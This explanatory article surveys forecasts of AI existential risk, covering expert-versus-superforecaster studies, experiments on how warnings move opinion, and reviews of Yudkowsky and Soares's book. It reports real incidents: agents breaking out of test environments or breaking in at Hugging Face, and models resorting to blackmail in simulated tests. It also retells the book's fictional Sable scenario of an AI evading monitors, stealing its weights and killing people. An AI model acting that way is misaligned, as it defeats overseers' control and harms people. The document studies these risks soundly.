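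In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the other causes of extinction, but the difference was largest for AI. For all causes combined, the median chance of extinction was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

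Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

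Overestimating how many people agree with you is a sign of bias. The pattern in the forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because a careful person could produce it too. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans will make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. They would also have had little reason to move towards the sceptics, since experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short term and so had few results to argue over.

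By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
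| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but these results all reflect the same burst of progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Over all 38 questions, which included the price of green hydrogen and carbon capture, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had simply predicted that nothing would change.

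The institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. It had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but readers can't use it to settle the argument, at least not until more questions resolve in 2030.

### An experiment with twenty-two people

Scott Alexander objected in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little time to absorb them. The institute had already run a smaller study in April and May 2023 that tests this objection. It was modeled on adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg,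 Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety specialists and other researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them through recommendations, starting with staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that AI could transform the world this century, and most questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. In about 35 moderated video calls, pairs of opponents had to summarise each other's views.

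| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% |

The concerned group changed their estimates only slightly, and little of that change was due to the sceptics. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

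The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A world where machines rule billions of people wouldn't count, though it would in AI Impacts' survey. The definition doesn't explain the disagreement, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

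By the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Ignorance of the other side's arguments was clearly not the main cause of disagreement for these 22 people. This is less certain for experts in general, because the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through the 2022 tournament, and a researcher who has never thought about the subject might be easier to persuade.

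### The search for cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. They and the moderators came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all about events that could happen by 2030. The institute turned the most promising ones into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four questions that people spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

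The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can make plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, illustrate the calculation. Blake, a sceptic, gave existential catastrophe a 0.2% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

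| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find these abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22%. The expected gap between the two is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, which is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction for this pair, the median one, at about 5%. The reduction comes entirely from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If METR does find these abilities, the gap will widen to 30.3 points.

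Agents that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, have shown only part of what the question requires.

A single crux could hardly have explained much more of the disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect to become much more worried, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later. If they thought there was more than a one-in-ten chance of their estimate rising to 1%, it should already be above 0.1%. The institute also didn't ask how people would react if several alarming things happened together, so the cruxes combined might explain considerably more than 5%.

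Six questions made no difference to the median person in either group. These included whether AI would lift American economic growth to 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Both are often debated in public.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters as a group came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. Most of the sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimate at all, and one explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

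The five researchers were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Soares has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives no sign that he has become more optimistic. In 2026, Christiano warned of "meaningful risk" and Nanda gave an estimate of at least 10%. Both still seem worried, though these statements don't show whether their estimates have fallen.

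### How soon AI could gain real power

The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years than about this century. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about several bad outcomes of AI, including human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
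|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

The groups gave similar totals but worried about different items on the list. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%. But many of the sceptics evidently had more doubt about the timing than about the danger itself.

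Concerned participants and sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

The concerned side's best evidence is that AI keeps reaching milestones earlier than forecast. In 2022, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. Each new model also makes further improvement easier to imagine, since developers can use it to help build the next one.

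Sceptics reply that a trend can stop. One of Field's respondents pointed out that anyone who extended the shrinking of transistors indefinitely would end up with impossibly small ones. Only 27% of his sample agreed that existing methods can produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists. The sceptics in the institute's study argued that AI's effects could be slow to arrive even if progress continues. Even if AI can do 95% of mental tasks, they said, the remaining 5% may be the ones that matter, as with self-driving cars, which took much longer than expected because of rare situations. They added that robots lag behind software and that businesses are slow to adopt new tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued similarly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even a very powerful technology changes society only as fast as people and institutions can adapt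 to it, which tends to take decades.

The test results favour the concerned side on how fast AI learns to do mental work. They are much weaker evidence about adoption, where history supports the sceptics. But slow adoption is reassuring only if the danger depends on it, and an AI that can break into other computers can be dangerous without anyone buying it.

### Whether people can control an AI's goals

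The concerned participants relied heavily on instrumental convergence. If they are right, developers can make a dangerous system by getting its goals slightly wrong, even if it isn't malicious, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. They also pointed out that many capable people had worked on alignment with limited success. Evan Hubinger's admission in September 2026 that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence supports this second point.

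The sceptics' best reply is that this theory is about machines nobody has built, and that existing machines don't obviously fit it. A language model produces text in response to a request. One of Field's respondents wrote that such models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives", and a sceptic in the institute's study argued that training a model and aligning it are the same process. If so, a company that wants a useful product has to make it do what people ask, and will get better at this with practice. Safeguards also don't have to be perfect to prevent the worst outcomes.

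Another crux was whether most people who had thought carefully about alignment would come to agree on a solution in theory. If they did, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Almost all of the danger the concerned see therefore depends on alignment being unsolved, while the sceptics have other reasons to feel safe.

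Real-world demonstrations would do more to persuade sceptics. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities described above, though they gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a limited demonstration, and it makes it harder to claim that autonomous agents are just tools. But an agent can overstep its limits during one task without having a lasting aim to gain power, and the argument about extinction depends on agents having such an aim.

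### Gradual or sudden harm

Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because people live in remote places, some would survive almost any attack, and others would fight back. An AI would have to become very capable, acquire a harmful goal, escape control, obtain weapons and kill everyone before anyone stopped it. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The sceptics also expected smaller accidents to come first and prompt governments to act.

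Yael objected that survival "looks conjunctive" too, meaning that it requires many things to go right. Developers have to solve alignment, rival companies have to use the solution, governments have to cooperate, and so on. If humanity needs five such successes and has an 80% chance of each, its chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Both calculations are correct, but they give opposite impressions because one breaks extinction into steps and the other does the same for survival. Neither works without a good reason to think that every step is necessary. A very capable AI might find another way to cause extinction, and people might survive several failures.

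The concerned also doubted that a warning would come in time. One of the stronger cruxes was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups saw such a drop as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself, which would leave little time to react.

The concerned participants didn't have a settled view about how smaller disasters would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. In their ten-minute forecasts, the median estimate was that two AI disasters with rising death tolls would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, their median was 17%, below their starting point of 25%. Differences in wording may explain part of this, but both answers make sense, because a disaster would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten people into controlling it.

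Some experts think the whole argument about sudden extinction misses the more likely danger. One of Field's respondents expected slow damage to society, with false news eroding a shared view of the world, automation increasing inequality and autonomous weapons making wars more frequent. Someone with this view could be very worried about AI and still count as a sceptic in the institute's study.

### What to expect by default

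When there is no direct evidence, forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. The sceptics started from how slowly the world tends to change and the poor record of long chains of theoretical argument in predicting events. Blake compared the fear of AI to the Y2K scare, when many people expected computers to fail on January 1, 2000. The concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived. As humans spread across the world, they drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, usually without intending to.

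Both comparisons have weaknesses. People design AI systems, train them to be helpful and test them before release, whereas mammoths had no such influence over humans. The long record of slow change comes from a world in which humans did all the thinking, which might not continue. One concerned participant sensibly concluded that nobody should begin with extreme confidence when different comparisons give such different starting points. That counts against both Yampolskiy's 99% and the sceptic's estimate of one in a billion.

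A single probability also doesn't show how much of it rests on evidence. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that a harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose the evidence supports catastrophe with a weight of 5% and safety with a weight of 60%. The remaining 35% is ignorance, so the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 5% to 40%. Two people who agree about the evidence can still give different probabilities, 5% if they assume that things will be fine unless shown otherwise and 40% if they assume the reverse.

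*Big bang, low bar* (2024) considers the problem as a question of policy. It criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing warnings by Stuart Russell and others as fearmongering, and argues that very little evidence is needed to justify taking a possible harm seriously if the harm is large enough. The argument doesn't establish how probable the harm is, but it does mean that people who disagree about the default can still agree that the subject deserves attention.

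Many of the institute's sceptics did agree. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. There is little sign that the institute's two groups disagreed about morals. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance.

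## Experiments on what warnings do to readers and listeners

The committed opponents in the Forecasting Research Institute's study barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument. People with less settled views change their answers more easily. In several recent experiments, a talk, a few articles or a handful of headlines about catastrophe made people more worried on average, but by at most about an eighth of the answer scale. None of the research teams surveyed participants again later, so nobody knows whether the worry lasted.

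### A book talk at Harvard

Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on March 11, 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes how the audience's views changed. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

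Attendees answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event. The main question was AI Impacts' direct question about extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Half of the 89 worked outside academia, 15% were retired and only four were undergraduates. Four in five said they had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments.

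The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) chose the same range both times, while 33% went up and 7% went down. The change in the median made a small shift look larger, as it did in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
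|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who went down are only two people, but the trend across the other rows is fairly clear. The obvious explanation is that arguments have the most effect on people who haven't heard them. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so someone impressed by the talk may have concluded that they had known little until then.

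Newcomers and people who knew the subject well also started with about the same estimates, which is puzzling. If hearing the arguments permanently raised people's estimates, those who had heard them before should have started higher. Perhaps their worry had faded, or they had since heard good objections. Newcomers who choose to attend such a talk may also be unusually worried before it starts.

### What the Harvard survey cannot show

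The Harvard survey had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions twice but heard a talk about something else in between. Something about the event probably caused the shift, since little else could have changed so many answers within about an hour. But Kestin and Soares can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of answering twice, sitting among worried people, or wanting to agree with the speaker. They acknowledge that anonymous answers reduce this social pressure but don't remove it.

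Their paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift, in which 29 people went up and 6 went down. The ratio compares this result with what one would expect if each change were equally likely to go either way. It is strong evidence against chance, but it doesn't show whether the arguments or something else caused the shift.

The audience was also self-selected, so we can't apply the result to the public, or even to Harvard. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. A sceptical audience might have changed its views less, or in the other direction.

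The question also told the audience to assume that nobody restrains the companies, so the 70% is not their forecast of what will happen. Someone who expects governments to step in could choose 60–80% and still think humanity will probably be fine.

Soares co-wrote both the book and the study and gave the talk, so he had an interest in the result. The paper acknowledges most of its weaknesses, but a replication by an independent team, with a control group, would be more convincing.

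### Short arguments, including one about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll. In the main round, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave their estimate again. One of the arguments was a dummy, included for comparison. The poll presented it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

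After reading, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument about music was among the three worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts thought the music argument's overall results looked much like those of the real arguments. Some people evidently change their answers after reading almost anything, which may explain an unknown part of the Harvard shift. Field's small reading test likewise found no clear difference between warnings and an article that didn't mention extinction.

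People also changed their estimates more often when they entered them with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

The least effective argument was the one from expert opinion, which included the claim that experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". A reader of the post suggested that people who had started with higher estimates lowered them towards the experts' number. This is plausible, because the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. If that is what happened, a journalist who cites AI Impacts' survey of researchers to alarm readers could reassure some of them instead.

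### Human-sounding language and a "Doomsday" packet

Popular articles often describe AI in human terms, with phrases such as "the model thinks" or "the system decides". Critics worry that this anthropomorphic language misleads readers about what the software can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this language changes people's views.

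The researchers recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the responses of the 815 who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about what they had read. Nobody with a computer science background could take part. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. The session took 38 minutes on average.

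The team randomly assigned each participant to one of five packets. Four contained neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. Each technology had an anthropomorphic version and a plain one with the same content. For example, the anthropomorphic version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain one said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

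The fifth packet, "Doomsday", went to 97 of the 815 people. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues included it to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's answers.

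The anthropomorphic language made no substantial difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The Doomsday packet did change some answers. The table shows the average changes on five-point scales, with the anthropomorphic version first in each pair.

| Measure | Doomsday | Language models | Recommendation systems |
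|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 |
| Safety testing can prevent harm and errors | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 |

Among Doomsday readers, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Their answers about whether AI would replace human workers didn't change, so the packet did not make them more pessimistic about everything.

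Hou and colleagues found no clear change in Doomsday readers' views on losing control, but their method may have hidden one. They compared each person's answers before and after reading, but the questions on this topic changed from mild statements, such as that humans may rely too much on AI, to stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to accept, but it fell least among Doomsday readers. Because people were assigned their reading at random, the neutral packets can serve as a control. Doomsday readers ended up about 0.2 steps more worried about losing control than people who read about language models. Comparing Doomsday readers with readers of all four neutral packets in the same way gives an effect on views of AI's social impact of about half a step, rather than 0.4.

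The packet combined warnings about distant catastrophes with present concerns, such as Hinton's fear that AI would flood the internet with false information, so it is unclear from the results which of these moved readers. The null result for anthropomorphic language comes from one short session, and Hou and colleagues note that years of such language might have a larger effect.

They also report strong evidence that Doomsday readers themselves used more human-sounding language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. But their Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the paper's own thresholds. It means the data are less than three times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none.

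### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to warnings about extinction because they expect these warnings to distract from harms that AI already causes. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Critics also point out that technology companies benefit if the debate is about hypothetical future machines instead of their current products.

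Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. If the hypothesis is right about individuals, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

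In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

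The table shows the average difference between people who read the existential headlines and the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

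The headlines made people more worried about existential risks, and concern about immediate harms was also higher in most comparisons. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It also didn't recur in the larger third study, where the result for the same question implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

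Respondents in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers forget about bias or misinformation. But the control group read nothing, so part of the increase in worry could come from reading any news about AI.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

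The caution is sensible, because the critics are often talking about institutions rather than individual readers. A person can rate both risks as high, but a parliament that spends a day on extinction can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't show what happens to political agendas, research funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A better test of the objection about institutions would compare how legislators, funders and editors divided their time, money and pages before and after the warnings of 2023.

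### Changing beliefs and prompting action

Some campaigners who fear extinction from AI think it is a poor subject for public campaigns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their experience. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall.

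This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the lowest-ranked ones have no effect. A message that loses to one about children's safety may still persuade people who read it by itself, and the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did persuade people that way. The ranking also depends on which three messages represent a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. The test also didn't require anyone to sign a petition or contact a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go further than their data allow when they call existential risk messages "ineffective".

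Their ranking does fit the polls, in which many Americans say they worry about extinction but few name AI as a top political issue. A warning can raise people's estimate of the danger without giving them a reason to act.

### How large the shifts were, and how long anyone measured them

The studies used different questions, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable. The table shows each shift as a share of the whole answer scale.

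| Study | Exposure | Shift | Share of scale | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | Talk and discussion, about an hour | +6.4 points in estimated risk | 6% | The same people beforehand |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | +1.3 points in estimated risk | 1% | The same people beforehand |
| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages of warnings | 0.5 steps less positive about AI's effect on society | 12% | Readers of neutral packets |
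| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with short texts | +0.25 to +0.28 in AI's capability to cause existential harm | 6–7% | People who read nothing |

The largest shift is on the mildest question, perhaps because people find it easier to become less positive about AI in general than to raise their estimate of the chance of extinction. Longer exposure doesn't clearly produce larger shifts. Five headlines moved people about as far along the scale as an hour at Harvard did, though on a different question.

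In all four studies, people gave their final answers in the same session as the talk or the reading. The effects could matter a great deal to public opinion if they last for years, especially if people keep encountering similar warnings, but would matter little if they fade within an hour. To measure how long they last, researchers would have to contact the same people again weeks or months later.

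None of these studies can show whether the warnings are true, because false arguments can also change people's beliefs. In the first round of AI Impacts' poll, each argument had counterarguments listed beneath it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average, although the danger from AI was the same in both rounds.

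## How reviewers judged "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The argument that Soares presented at Harvard comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times best-seller that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published in September 2025. The physicist Max Tegmark called the book the most important of the decade, while the New York Times's reviewer compared it to a Scientology manual. Several critics who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of AI examined its argument closely and concluded that it proves less than the title claims, while others thought it proved nothing.

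Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to build a superintelligence. He soon became more worried about the dangers, and has argued for almost two decades that such a machine would kill everyone. Soares is MIRI's president.

### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, every human will die. They don't say when, and they aren't worried about current AI systems. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) and Changing Lanes' *Book Review* both break the argument into steps, which the table combines.

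| Step | What Yudkowsky and Soares offer | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will be able to build a superintelligence | Companies' stated plans, the lack of any physical law against it, and past inventions such as the aeroplane | Facts and historical comparison |
| Engineers grow AI systems and don't understand them | An account of how companies train language models | Established fact |
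| A system trained to succeed comes to want things | A chess program and a self-driving taxi | Thought experiment |
| Its wants will differ from those its makers intended | Human evolution, a fictional chatbot called Mink, and a few real incidents | Mostly analogy and parable |
| Pursuing them would kill everyone | Reasoning about resources, with answers to five objections | Argument without data |
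| The AI would win the conflict | A modern army against the cavalry of 1825, and a story about an AI called Sable | Analogy and fictional scenario |
| People get only one try at making it safe | Space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security | Historical analogy |
| Development must therefore stop | The treaties that control nuclear weapons | Policy conclusion |

Engineers grow an AI system by arranging billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure and running an algorithm that adjusts them as it processes trillions of words. The finished numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. Nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave, much as parents can't tell a child's character from its DNA.

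Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI "wants" an outcome if it acts to bring it about, whether or not it feels anything. They say the chess program Stockfish wants to win, for example, because it defends its pieces and sets traps. A taxi that must find its way in any city can't rely on memorised turns, so it needs a map and something like a destination it is trying to reach. On this view, companies are also training AI to want things when they train it to succeed at a growing range of tasks.

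The main analogy for the next step is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. It gave them a taste for sugar, and they later invented calorie-free sweeteners. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to Mink, an AI trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink locks people in cages and makes them chat happily all day. In the other versions, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the humans, enjoys strings of nonsense more than conversation, or likes angry partners for reasons no one could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications at once.

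The AI in these stories kills people without hating them. It might need the oxygen in the atmosphere for something else, or produce so much waste heat that people can't survive, and it would have no reason to avoid either.

A fictional company runs its AI, Sable, on all of its chips at once to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable develops a way of thinking that its monitors can't follow and hides instructions in the weaker model that the company sells to the public. Copies of that model steal Sable's weights and hack cryptocurrency accounts to pay for computers. They then release a virus that seems like a light cold but gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, people give Sable more and more computing power until it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one example of how things might go, not as a forecast.

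Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which an international authority would monitor anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Companies currently use tens of thousands to train a leading model. Governments would also ban research into more efficient AI and, as a last resort, bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply, even at the risk of nuclear war.

### Who accepted the conclusion

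Some critics agreed with much of the book and recommended it. Alexander called it impressive and a good introduction for ordinary readers, although he puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, considered it the best long explanation of why everyone would die. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, and said anyone who cares about the future should read it. Huntington (2026), reviewing it for doctors in the journal *Family Medicine*, described the tone as "not shrill".

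Other critics shared the fear but thought the authors had argued badly. Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, says she takes the danger of superintelligent AI seriously but advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees that no company should be building superintelligence but calls the book the most frustrating she has read in several years. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* hoped for a warning that would wake everyone up but found the book a chore to read. A reader who posted *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the Effective Altruism Forum had expected a detailed account of how modern AI works and why it might be dangerous, and was disappointed.

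Several critics rejected the book's conclusion. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) said that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no meaningful evidence. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize, and they noted that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. Neil Chilson, in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objected to the book's reasoning and to what he called the "casual authoritarianism" of its remedy. In the Atlantic, Adam Becker called Yudkowsky and Soares earnest but wrong, and Jacob Aron of New Scientist thought their argument fatally flawed. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* dismissed the book as "third-rate sci-fi", but Paul Wood, in the same magazine, called it important.

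A few critics were undecided. Gary Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, summed up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Kraus thinks it is too early for either side to be confident.

Reviewers' opinions of the writing didn't match their opinions of the danger. Aron rejected the argument but found the book extremely readable, while Transformer's reviewer, who shares much of the authors' concern, complained of "painful prose". The complaints about style therefore probably don't stem from disagreement with the argument. Style can affect how many people the book persuades, and Changing Lanes' reviewer worries that calling nuclear war "a bad day" will put off politicians, but it doesn't affect whether the book is right. The same is true of attacks on the authors. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) is largely about Yudkowsky's influence and personality, whereas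 Piper, who knows and likes him, insists that all that matters is whether his claims are correct.

### Analogy in place of evidence

Barnett and colleagues counted the words in the chapter on why AI would end up with the wrong goals. The chapter has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about Mink's company, but almost no research on real AI systems. Parables like these can help explain a claim but aren't evidence for it, because the author decides how they end.

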